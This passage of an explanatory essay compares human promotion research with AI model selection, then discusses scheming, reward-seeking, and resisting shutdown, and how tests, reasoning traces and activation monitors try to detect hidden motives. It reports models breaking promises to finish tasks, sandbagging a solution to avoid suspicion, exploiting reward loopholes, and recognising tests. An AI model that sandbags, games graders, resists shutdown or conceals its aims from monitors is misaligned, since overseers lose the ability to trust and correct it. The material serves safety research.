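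Comparing only people who got promoted can also mislead. A mediocre seller who becomes a manager probably had some other strength that the firm noticed, so mediocre sellers in general might manage badly. Benson and colleagues therefore looked at people who got the job only because their firm was promoting unusually many workers that month. Even in this group, better sellers made worse managers.

Benson and colleagues estimate that firms could have raised the average quality of their new managers by 30% if they had promoted purely on managerial potential. Workers whose records showed sales shared with more colleagues made better managers, but firms weren't consistently more likely to promote them. The firms may have had good reasons, because the hope of promotion for high sales makes workers sell harder, and if firms rewarded shared sales, workers could start adding colleagues' names to sales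 they had made alone.

Marginal Revolution's *The Peter Principle and exploiting overconfident workers* (2025) describes another explanation, from the economists Matthias Fahn and Nicholas Klein, for why firms promote people into jobs they do badly. In their account, firms promote overconfident workers because they can pay them less. These workers overestimate their chances of further promotion, so a firm can offer them a grander career path instead of more money.

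The sales records show that firms that promote people based on results in one job can get the wrong people for the next one. The records don't include people's motives or who turned down an offer, so this evidence doesn't show that promotion favours people who want power.

### Psychopathic traits and leadership

Personality studies bear more directly on motive. *Shall We Serve the Dark Lords?* (Landay, Harms and Credé, 2019) combined 92 samples of people measured for psychopathic traits. These traits had a weak positive correlation with becoming a leader and a weak negative one with leading effectively. They had a moderate negative correlation with transformational leadership, a style that relies on inspiring people.

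By convention, a weak correlation is about 0.1. At that strength, about 53 of every 100 people with above-average psychopathic traits would also score above average on becoming a leader, compared with 50 if the two were unrelated. Credé told Iowa State University (2018) that there was "simply no evidence" that psychopaths fill every executive suite.

In a summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, two of the researchers explain that psychopathy combines a lack of empathy with impulsiveness and boldness. The boldness might account for the small advantage. Men with psychopathic traits were more likely to become leaders, while women with them were less likely to be rated as effective.

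A good first impression, or a greater readiness to put oneself forward, would probably explain the small advantage better than good work would. PsyPost's *Researchers confirm the detrimental effects of psychopathic traits on job performance* reports a newer analysis of 166 samples, in which people with stronger psychopathic traits tended to do their tasks worse. If firms promoted strictly by results, they would promote slightly fewer such people than if they promoted at random.

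### Fourteen years of disagreeable people

*People with disagreeable personalities ... do not have an advantage in pursuing power at work* (Anderson, Sharps and colleagues, 2020) used personality tests that students at American universities had taken before any of them had power. The researchers contacted the same people about 14 years later. They defined power as rank, influence over decisions and control over subordinates.

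Disagreeable students did not end up with more power in either the first study (457 people) or the second (214 people). Extraverted students did, with a standardised effect of about 0.25 in both. The first study's estimate for disagreeableness was 0.045, with a plausible range from −0.04 to 0.14. That range rules out a large advantage but not one as small as Landay and colleagues found for psychopathic traits, so the two findings don't conflict. Only about a third of the people contacted for the first study replied, but their personalities matched those of the people who didn't.

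In the second study, coworkers also rated how each person behaved. These are the correlations:

| Behaviour at work | With power | With earlier disagreeableness | With earlier extraversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive, such as intimidating others | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Political, such as building useful alliances | 0.49 | −0.09 | 0.37 |
| Generous, such as caring about others' well-being | 0.36 | −0.23 | 0.21 |
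| Competent | 0.45 | −0.11 | 0.28 |

Disagreeable people gained some power by intimidating others but lost about as much by being less generous. Anderson and colleagues add that power can make people more disagreeable, which would help explain why unpleasant bosses seem so common.

However, being disagreeable is not the same as wanting power. Political behaviour had the strongest link with power, and disagreeable people did no more of it than anyone else. Someone who badly wanted to run a company could be friendly, competent and well connected, and would probably do better than a bully.

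Other studies suggest that extraversion explains some of the apparent success of darker traits. *Narcissism and Leadership*, another combined analysis, found that narcissists were more likely to become leaders but no better at leading, and that extraversion could account for their advantage. *Predicting Leader Emergence with Bright and Dark Traits* found that leaders were less Machiavellian than other people. When the study allowed for overlap between traits, only extraversion, openness and dominance predicted who became a leader. Dominance is probably the closest of these to a wish for power, so this is some evidence for the popular suspicion that people who want power are more likely to become leaders.

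### People who want to be in charge

Researchers have recently begun more direct studies of the wish to lead. *How Do You Identify a Good Manager?* (Weidmann, Vecci and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 555 people solved problems in teams of three at a University of Essex laboratory. The manager decided who worked on which type of problem. A team's score was its score on its weakest type, so a manager who lost track of one type could ruin the result. Each manager led four different teams, which let the researchers separate the manager's contribution from the other members' abilities.

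Before starting, everyone rated from 1 to 10 how much they wanted to be the manager. In about half of the sessions, the people who wanted the job most got it, and in the rest, managers were chosen by lottery. Teams whose managers had most wanted the job did 0.1 standard deviations worse than teams with managers chosen by lottery. People who wanted the job tended to be male, more extraverted and more willing to take risks, and they overestimated their social skills. Managers and workers earned the same on average, so people probably didn't want to manage mainly for the money.

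Weidmann and colleagues found job histories for 73 participants, and those who had managed well in the laboratory also won more promotions at work. The sample is small and mostly young, but the result suggests that real promotions depend partly on managerial skill and not just on who wants them.

The most direct support for the claim about power comes from a study described by VU Amsterdam, which linked both extraversion and low integrity to an ambition to lead, and that ambition to reaching senior posts. The study found weaker evidence that ambition explains how people with these personalities reach those posts. Ambition doesn't seem to make people better leaders, though. Stanford GSB's *Don’t Confuse Ambition With Effective Leadership* describes a study of more than 450 executives in which the more ambitious ones gave themselves higher ratings but did not get higher ratings from their colleagues.

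Who applies for a promotion can by itself have a large effect on who gets it. Suppose a fifth of a firm's staff strongly want power and half of them apply for a senior post, while only a tenth of the others do. In a firm of 1,000 people, 100 applicants would strongly want power and 80 would not. Even if the firm chose among them at random, without considering their results, it would have a 56% chance of appointing someone who strongly wants power.

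People also apply for different reasons. In *What Would You Do to Get Ahead?* (Harrison, 2025), the organisational psychologist Charles O'Reilly warns against choosing leaders who want only money, fame and status. O'Reilly was ambitious too, but left the army for an academic career because it offered more freedom to follow his interests. Applicants for a senior post will include both people who want power for an instrumental reason, such as building a hospital, and people with the acquisitive goal of simply being in charge.

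### Models don't apply for promotion

A checkpoint becomes a candidate because a developer saved it, whatever the model's dispositions. Models therefore don't choose to enter the contest, and that choice is the part of the explanation for ambitious people's promotion that has the best evidence. If the firm of 1,000 entered all its staff automatically and then held its lottery, people who want power would get the post 20% of the time, which is their share of the staff.

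Promotion contests also differ from AI model selection in what the winner gets. Employees can look forward for years to a chief executive's salary, status and control, which gives ambitious ones a reason to work late or gamble on a risky project. A winning checkpoint is released or trained further, which gives a model a reason to try harder only if it already cares about being chosen.

Goel and Thakor's argument about risk applies to AI models much better, because it doesn't require any motive. If ten equally able models take a test once and one of them has more variable scores, that model is the most likely to come first. Benson and colleagues' finding also applies, because a developer who picks the model that programs best on its own to direct a team of other agents is doing much the same as a firm that promotes its best salesperson to manager.

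### Training makes the candidates

People join a firm with desires they formed over decades. Promotion mostly selects among these people rather than changing what they want, so a firm with no power-hungry employees can't promote one, even if its contest would favour such a person. The job may change people, as Anderson and colleagues note, but only after the firm has promoted them.

Managers join a firm with dispositions formed earlier in life, whereas a model's dispositions are formed by training itself. The developer may use the same kind of test score to shape those dispositions during training and later to decide whether to release the model. A firm would have comparable influence only if it could turn all its cautious managers into gamblers by paying them for good results.

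This difference can make AI systems either safer or more dangerous than the human comparison implies. There is no reason to assume that a group of checkpoints includes one that seeks power, as there would be with a large group of people. But if training rewards taking more access than a task needs, all the candidates can acquire the habit, and then even a perfectly fair selection will pick a model that has it.

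### What employers and developers can check

An employer can interview a candidate, ask for references and watch how they behave over several years, including when little is at stake. Coworkers also notice a lot about each other, and those in Anderson and colleagues' second study largely agreed on who had power and how each person behaved. A new model has no such history, although its predecessors do, and its developer may have only weeks to test it.

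The developer can also repeat a test as often as it likes, which almost eliminates the benefit of being erratic. Suppose that one of ten models has scores that vary twice as much from run to run as the others', and that the models differ in ability as much as a steady model's scores differ from run to run. If each model takes the test once, the erratic one will come first about 19% of the time. If the developer averages 100 runs, its chance falls to just over 10%. Repetition doesn't remove the advantage of a model that cheats in the same way in every run.

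A developer can also test a model in the new job before giving it that job. Firms mostly have to guess how well a salesperson would manage a team, and they can't easily undo a bad promotion. One copy of a model can direct a hundred simulated teams in an afternoon while another continues the old work. Developers can avoid the Peter Principle this way only if they run these tests and give them more weight than the original benchmark.

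Developers can also read a model's written reasoning and examine its internal calculations, neither of which an employer can do with a person. These methods are imperfect, but if developers use them to find a tendency to take too much access, they can train the model against it and test it again. A firm that finds the same tendency in a manager can only change the manager's incentives, restrict the manager's powers or replace the manager.

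However, a mistake can spread much further when a developer releases the wrong model than when a firm promotes the wrong person. The firm has one bad manager, whose colleagues have different motives and may object. The model may be put to work in thousands of companies on the same day, and where its copies supervise one another, they will probably share the same fault.

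## Can results alone reveal what a system wants?

A developer who picks a model by its score learns that the model did well, but not why. One system might want only to finish its task, while another might want resources and use the task to get them. When extra resources help with the task, both systems will get them and can earn the same score. More results of the same kind won't distinguish the two, so the developer has to find a situation in which they would act differently, or look at something other than results.

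### How much a success changes the odds

Bayes' rule gives the exact effect of a result on the odds between two explanations:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the result under the first explanation / chance of the result under the second)

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 1% chance that a model has an acquisitive goal and a 99% chance that it has only directed competence. If either kind of model would pass a test 90% of the time, a pass multiplies the 1-to-99 odds of an acquisitive goal by 0.90 / 0.90, which is 1. The chance of an acquisitive goal therefore stays at 1%, even after a thousand passes.

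Results are informative if the success rates differ. Say that the acquisitive model would pass 95% of the time and the other 90%, and that the developer drops any model that fails. When a model has passed 50 independent tests in a row, the odds have grown by a factor of

(0.95 / 0.90)^50 ≈ 14.9

and the chance of an acquisitive goal has risen from 1% to about 13%. The same sum gave the investor who reinvested 95% of their wealth nearly fifteen times as much as the one who reinvested 90%.

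An unbroken run of successes is a special case, though. The acquisitive model fails half as often, so each failure halves the odds that the model being tested is acquisitive. With 47 passes and 3 failures, the odds grow by a factor of only 1.6. With 45 passes and 5 failures, they shrink to about a third of their starting value. Similar tests also provide less evidence than the formula implies, because a model that passes one will probably pass the rest.

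A bigger problem is that the 15-fold increase supports any explanation that would raise the success rate to 95%, and a desire for resources is only one. A more skilful model with no such desire might also pass 95% of the time, and then no number of passes would change the odds between that model and the acquisitive one. In the simulated vending business, a record balance was good evidence of commercial skill, but it couldn't show whether the model wanted money or was just following its instructions well.

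An automatic scorer that checks only whether the work is finished removes even more information. *Alignment by Socialization* models this kind of test environment as one that rewards the task action in every situation, including those where the people in charge would have wanted the agent to hold back. Its scores can't show whether an agent would respect those people's judgement, because that judgement never affects them.

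### Opposite preferences behind the same behaviour

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved a more general result in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018). They treat behaviour as the product of a reward function, which represents what an agent wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions. An observer sees only the behaviour, and many pairs of reward function and planner would produce it.

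Someone who loses at chess may have wanted to win but played badly, or may have lost on purpose. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that three extreme explanations fit any agent's behaviour, even if we know what it would do in every situation. The agent may be perfectly rational and want exactly what it did. It may be perfectly irrational, always doing the worst thing for its aims, and want the opposite. Or it may want nothing, and have a planner that produces the same actions whatever its goals.

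Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest explanation of an agent's behavior doesn't settle what the agent wants, because the extreme explanations are about as simple as any other. An observer therefore has to add assumptions about how rational the agent is. People make such assumptions about each other all the time, usually without noticing.

The theorem is less discouraging for AI developers than it sounds. If two models would act identically in every situation, it hardly matters for safety which of them really wants power. Developers mostly need to predict what a model will do in situations they haven't tested. They can also assume that a very capable model isn't systematically working against its own aims. They still face the more ordinary problem that several motives fit the test results but lead to different behaviour elsewhere, and better tests can reduce this ambiguity.

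### Motives that all earn top marks

Two researchers at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI, proposed the behavioural selection model in 2025 to work out which motives training favours. They define a motive loosely, as any pattern in a model that pushes it towards actions it predicts will have a certain result. Both "close every bracket" and "take over the world" count as motives. Training strengthens motives that lead to rewarded actions.

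The model is a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. For a coding agent, a simplified version is

actions → tests passed and good reviews → reward → influence on the released model → long-term results

Capable models with quite different aims along this chain could all earn the highest possible reward:

| Motive | What the model aims at | Likely behaviour after release |
|---|---|---|
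| Fitness-seeking | Reward, or something close to it, such as being the version that developers release | Continues to do whatever it thinks is being scored or will keep it in use |
| Scheming | A long-term result, such as power, for which it first has to be released | Takes power when it has a good opportunity |
| A combination of narrower motives | Passing tests where there are tests, pleasing reviewers where there are reviewers, and so on | Depends on the particular motives, and may closely resemble training |

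Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that reward isn't an especially likely target within the first group, and that it is far from certain that any such motive will arise.

A desire for resources can appear at two places in the graph. A desire to gather resources during coding tasks comes before reward, because more memory might help the code pass its tests. Training would strengthen this motive to the extent that it helped, but it could only earn the top score in combination with other motives, since the agent also has to do something useful with the memory. A desire for lasting power comes after release. It can earn the top score even on tasks with no resources to gather, because a schemer will do whatever gets it released. So an agent that takes extra servers during training may be less dangerous than one that doesn't.

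The motive a developer intends often wouldn't earn the highest score. If a faulty unit test rewards a wrong answer, a model that tries to do what its developer wants will lose points. This makes the intended motive less likely but still possible, because training stops long before every model reaches the highest possible score. Some models finish training without ever having tried a cheat that would have raised their score.

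### What was plausible before training

These motives can earn equal reward, so judging which one a system has depends on how plausible each was to begin with (the "old odds" in Bayes' rule). The main considerations favor different motives.

A single general aim might take fewer parameters to represent than a long list of habits, which favours fitness-seeking and scheming. Far more long-term goals would lead a model to scheme than there are targets close to reward. But a schemer has to work out that earning reward serves its goal, while a model that wants reward can skip this step. A model with narrow habits needs even less reasoning. Pretraining and the developer's descriptions of good behaviour may favour the intended motive, because they make it familiar to the model before reinforcement learning begins.

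The argument from the number of goals seems the weakest, because training doesn't pick goals at random from a list. The argument from the starting point has more support. In Google DeepMind's comparison, Gemini models behaved much the same in safety tests with and without reinforcement learning. Geodesic, a research group that studies what models are like before heavy reinforcement learning, uses a toy model to illustrate "rich-get-richer" dynamics. Reflection AI's equation implies a similar pattern, because rare behaviours spread slowly under it.

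The behavioural selection model leaves out some things that could matter more than any of this. A capable model might reflect on its aims and revise them, or copies of a model might influence each other through a shared memory. The order of events can matter too. A model penalised early on for a clumsy form of cheating may never discover the subtle form that would have earned more reward.

### When selection turns a means into an end

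Simulated animals provide some evidence that selection can make an agent value a means for its own sake. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto (2009) placed agents in a small grid with boxes that could contain food. Each agent learned during its life from an internal reward function. The researchers tried many functions and looked for the one whose agents ate the most.

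In one version, no food appeared during the first half of an agent's life. The best reward function still rewarded opening boxes for its own sake, so the agents learned to open them while they were empty and were ready when the food came. In another experiment, the agents could eat only when they weren't thirsty. Success again depended only on eating, but the best reward functions also penalized thirst, so agents with these functions wanted water too.

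Money is a fairly direct parallel. If it had reliably helped agents succeed over many generations, selection might favour agents that simply like having it. But the experiment made this easy because the researchers selected among reward functions, separately from what each agent learned during its life. AI developers normally choose one reward function and train a model on it, so any drive has to develop within the model. Lineages of automatons that each inherit instructions from a successful parent would match the experiment more closely.

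The simulated agents were also simple learners that couldn't reason from water to food. A capable planner that understands what money is for has less need of a built-in liking for it. An aim might still change through disuse, as some of the arguments about scheming suggest. If a schemer never has to do anything during training except earn reward, the parts that encode why it wanted reward could fade, leaving a model that wants reward for its own sake. By the same reasoning, a model that always needed more computing power might end up wanting computing power for its own sake.

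### Goals that training leaves undecided

In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023), Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar try to calculate what a typical trained agent would do in a new situation. They call a goal training-compatible if it fits everything the agent learned to do in training. They assume the agent has one of these goals, chosen at random, and faces a new choice between letting itself be shut down and carrying on.

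Training hasn't determined how much the agent values the new outcomes. Suppose it could reach any of nine outcomes by continuing to run, and that these nine and shutdown are all equally likely to be the outcome it values most. If it cares enough about the future, it will avoid shutdown under 90% of the goals compatible with its training. With 99 outcomes instead of nine, the figure is 99%. This can happen even if the agent doesn't dislike shutdown, because there are more ways for something else to be better.

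In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that the leading theorems of this type don't establish that AI agents are likely to seek power. One obvious objection is to the assumption of a random goal, which Krakovna and Kramar acknowledge is a simplification. The 90% figure depends entirely on that assumption. If developers have trained a model on thousands of conversations to stop when asked, its tendency to comply or resist isn't random, even if the next request comes in an unfamiliar form.

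Avoiding shutdown is also a modest kind of power-seeking. An agent that keeps working after someone tells it to stop may have no interest in extra money or servers. The theorem is most useful as a warning that good results in training are compatible with many goals, and that many of those goals could lead to bad behaviour later. Only evidence about actual models can show how likely the bad ones are.

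### Changing what a model believes about its grader

The best such evidence so far concerns a desire for reward, which is easier to test than a desire for resources. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, asked whether models follow their users and developers or their grader, the automatic process that scores their answers. A model that follows its grader behaves identically to one that follows its users and developers while the grader rewards what developers want. The team therefore changed what models believed about the grader and measured whether the models' behaviour changed too.

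To plant a belief, the team fine-tuned a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, staff memos and style guides, that presented the belief as fact. In one set, the grader prefers single quotation marks in code and OpenAI's leaders prefer double ones. The team trained a second copy of the model on documents with the preferences swapped. If each copy tends to use the grader's supposed style, the grader's supposed preferences influence the model more than the leaders' do. The documents never described an AI model following anyone's preference, so the models had no example to imitate.

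The test had to set two authorities against each other, because early trials with one authority at a time gave about the same result whichever authority the documents described. For example, a model that the team had trained to please OpenAI's leaders read that EU law favoured a certain coding style, reasoned that the leaders would want to obey the law, and adopted the style.

The team then checked the improved method on three models it had trained: one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please the leaders. The method identified the right authority in nearly every comparison. The exception was the user-pleasing model, which leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four sets of tasks.

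The main experiment used four checkpoints from a single reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 model, which aimed at capability and included no safety training. The team made 36 fine-tunes of each checkpoint, covering three aspects of coding style and every pairing of the grader, users, leaders and EU law. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, the grader's influence grew during training relative to each of the other three. Pairings without the grader changed comparatively little. If later checkpoints had merely become better at absorbing documents, the gaps in those pairings should have widened too. The increase in the grader's influence was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks, but results were mixed on the other two.

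Quotation marks are harmless, so the team also tested honesty. A model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, then choose between keeping the promise and finishing its task. In the documents, the leaders' preference was always the opposite of the grader's.

| Checkpoint | Promises broken if it believes the grader rewards finished tasks | Promises broken if it believes the grader rewards honesty |
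|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Changing the belief multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 at the early checkpoint and about 68 at the late one. Each percentage comes from roughly 300 attempts, so luck can't explain the difference. In a second task, which gave the model an incentive to falsify a report, the late checkpoint was also much more sensitive to the change in belief.

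The late checkpoint already broke its promise about 87% of the time before it had seen any of the documents, so learning that the grader rewards finished tasks didn't make an honest model dishonest. Learning instead that the grader rewards honesty led it to keep most of its promises, even though its supposed leaders wanted the task finished. A developer who saw only this second version would probably think the model was trustworthy.

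Training that rewards cheating seems to strengthen a model's tendency to shift towards a grader's preference. Redwood Research had trained two models on coding tasks that they could pass by editing the unit tests. On one matter of style, the cheating version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original. The cheating version of Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 shifted by 15 points, compared with 2 for the original.

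Højmark and colleagues caution that these results come from one training run of one family of models, mostly on short programming tasks, and that the released o3 had more training than the checkpoints. They also note that models don't always recall the planted beliefs during a complex task. Negative results are therefore hard to interpret, including the later test that found no such effect in Olmo 3. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes current models' score-chasing as increasingly similar to fitness-seeking but still somewhat incoherent, which seems fair.

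The method also can't distinguish a model that wants reward for its own sake from a schemer that wants reward to protect some other goal. It doesn't measure acquisitiveness either, since a reward-seeker would gather servers only if it believed a grader would count them toward its score. Researchers could adapt the method by teaching one copy of an agent that unused computing credit remains available after a job, and another copy that the credit expires as soon as the job ends. An agent with an acquisitive goal should collect more credit in the first case, while one that cares only about the job should collect the same amount in both.

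### Why varied training may favour general motives

One explanation for the growth of reward-seeking is that training can reinforce a general motive in every environment. If 10,000 training attempts are spread evenly over 10 environments, a habit that helps in only one environment has 1,000 chances to earn reward. With 1,000 environments, it has only 10 chances. A motive that helps in every environment has 10,000 chances in both cases.

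*Physics of RL* explores this idea with a toy mathematical model. In the model, the rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied training has to be before reward-seeking dominates. Each tenfold drop in the starting rate multiplies the variety required by about the same factor. If that holds for real models, making reward-seeking rare before training would only delay it, since developers keep adding new environments.

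Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research want to replace such qualitative arguments with measurements. Their framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and they checked it on several reinforcement learning pipelines. It predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computing, favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. This prediction supports the toy model's conclusion, but the framework doesn't by itself show how strong these pressures are in the largest commercial training runs.

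Variety in environments would likewise favor a habit of gathering resources if extra resources helped in most of them. In self-contained tasks like METR's, extra resources usually help only a little. The habit would help much more in training on long commercial projects, where a budget left over from one stage helps with the next.

These frameworks track how often a trait appears, not whether a model wants anything. In a small simulation by Soubki and colleagues, a trait that merely correlated with reward became more common even though the simulated policy had no aims. Rising resource use during training would be a reason to investigate, but it wouldn't reveal a motive.

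### Situations where the motives lead to different actions

Højmark and colleagues describe a video game agent that was rewarded for reaching a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run right instead of looking for the coin. No number of perfect scores with the coin in its usual place would have revealed this, but the simple test of moving the coin makes it obvious.

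For resources, the equivalent of moving the coin is to separate having them from doing the job well. These are the actions to expect from the three agents with cloud credit:

| Test | Directed competence | Instrumental acquisition | Acquisitive goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The job is over and $400 is left | Returns it | Returns it once the result is secure | Keeps it |
| A new job needs no servers | Releases the servers | Releases the servers | Looks for a reason to keep them |
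| An order to stop | Stops | May resist if its aim is unfinished | May resist if stopping costs it resources |
| A higher score for returning what is unused | Returns it | Returns it unless its aim needs it | Keeps it if it values the money more than the score |

Ordering an agent to stop reveals more about what it wants after it has finished its job than halfway through. An agent that resists midway may only be trying to finish, like those that worked around restrictions to complete their tasks. If the test is to change the agent's job, the new job should be small and finite, such as summarising a letter. Money is useful for almost any open-ended aim, so an agent that keeps saving after its job changes from "grow this company" to "cure this disease" hasn't revealed much about whether it wants money for its own sake.

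Rewarding restraint helps to separate a desire for resources from a desire for reward. If an agent understands that returning $400 would raise its score but keeps the money anyway, it can't be keeping it for the score. Developers can also reverse the test by credibly offering a high reward for something harmful. A model that wants reward should accept, while a schemer that wants to be released should refuse, because accepting would expose it. A well-behaved model should also refuse, so refusal doesn't distinguish it from a schemer.

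Such tests can change the odds much faster than ordinary results can. Suppose an acquisitive agent would keep the $400 in 60% of tests, and an agent with only directed competence would keep it by mistake in 2%. Each time an agent keeps the money, the odds that it has an acquisitive goal grow 30-fold. If the chance starts at 1%, keeping the money twice raises it to about 90%, whereas 50 straight successes at the job raised it to 13%.

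The calculation assumes that mistakes are independent, but an agent might keep servers running every time because training never taught it to shut them down. Researchers could check for this by using an unfamiliar resource or by making the money slightly troublesome to keep. An agent that wants resources should still make the effort to get or keep them, whereas one acting from habit should not.

### Looking inside the model

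A model's reasoning can reveal a motive, but only if the model writes the motive down. In tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, the early and late o3 checkpoints reasoned explicitly about graders in 30–32% of transcripts and took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%, so at least some of those actions came without that reasoning. Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic in which a Claude Mythos model that had gained access to the correct answers deliberately submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

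Researchers can also examine a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. Using a monitor, Anthropic found signs that Claude Opus 4.8 was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model had mentioned one. Anthropic also found that Claude Fable 5 internally distinguished environments that were easier to cheat in from harder ones, and the distinction grew during training. When researchers pushed the model's activations away from its representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because it shows that the representation was helping the model earn reward.

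Finding that a model represents which environments are easy to cheat in doesn't prove that it wants to cheat, because a model trying hard not to cheat may also need to represent this. To identify an acquisitive goal from a model's internal representations, researchers would need to locate a representation of gaining resources and show that weakening it reduces hoarding when no task needs the resources. A model that represents money accurately because it is doing the accounts should not show this effect.

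### When the test decides which model survives

Developers will want to use these tests to choose among models, and this changes what a pass means. Suppose a developer has 1,000 candidates, of which 900 are restrained, 80 are openly acquisitive, and 20 are acquisitive but recognise the test and behave well in it. The restrained models and those that hide their acquisitiveness pass 95% of the time, and the openly acquisitive ones pass 10% of the time.

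| | Acquisitive share of remaining candidates | Share of those that conceal it |
|---|---|---|
| Before testing | 10% | 20% |
| After one test | 3.1% | 70% |
| After two tests | 2.3% | 96% |

Testing is worthwhile, since it removes more than three quarters of the acquisitive candidates. But a third test of the same kind would remove almost none of those left, because nearly all of them are models it can't detect. Real groups of candidates may contain no concealing models, in which case the test would work much better.

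A developer who retrains a model until it passes has a harder problem. Suppose each new version has a 20% chance of being restrained, a 75% chance of being openly acquisitive and a 5% chance of being secretly acquisitive. Even if the test catches every openly acquisitive version, the first version to pass has a one in five chance of being secretly acquisitive. That chance is the same however many versions failed earlier, because each new version is four times as likely to be restrained as secretly acquisitive. To reduce the risk, the developer has to change the training so that this ratio rises.

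Using the test as a training reward can also create concealment. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four "vulnerability games", in which models could earn reward through loopholes such as tampering with the reward or grading their own work. The models often learned to exploit the loopholes even though nobody had told them to. Training on a restraint test with a loophole would probably teach models to exploit that too. If the scorer checks only the company's main account, for example, training would reward an agent for hiding its surplus somewhere else.

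Some models already reason about how training will change them. Højmark and Newman (2026), in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, found that GLM-5.3 occasionally considered, unprompted, whether a bad action now could make such actions more likely later. In their examples, it seemed to be protecting goals that it thought its developers shared. But a model with an acquisitive goal could reason the same way and behave well until training ended to protect that goal.

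Developers still have reason to train for restraint. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI used realistic situations to train traits including risk awareness and corrigibility (accepting correction), and the improvements extended beyond the training domains. But it is hard to tell whether such training has changed what a model aims at or only what it believes graders want. Planting opposite beliefs about the grader, as in the o3 experiment, is a reasonable way to check. If the newly restrained model starts hoarding when it believes that graders no longer care, the training has mostly taught it what graders want.

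That check works only while models don't recognize it as a test. Højmark and colleagues report that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 treated a conflict between grader and user as a test and wrote its code in the user's style. They also doubt that planting beliefs will keep working on models that can detect it. Inspecting activations is harder for a model to anticipate, but a developer who trains a model until an activation monitor stops raising alarms may get one whose motives the monitor can't detect. Keeping some tests and monitors out of training is safer, though a developer who withholds a model because of a bad result is still selecting on that result.
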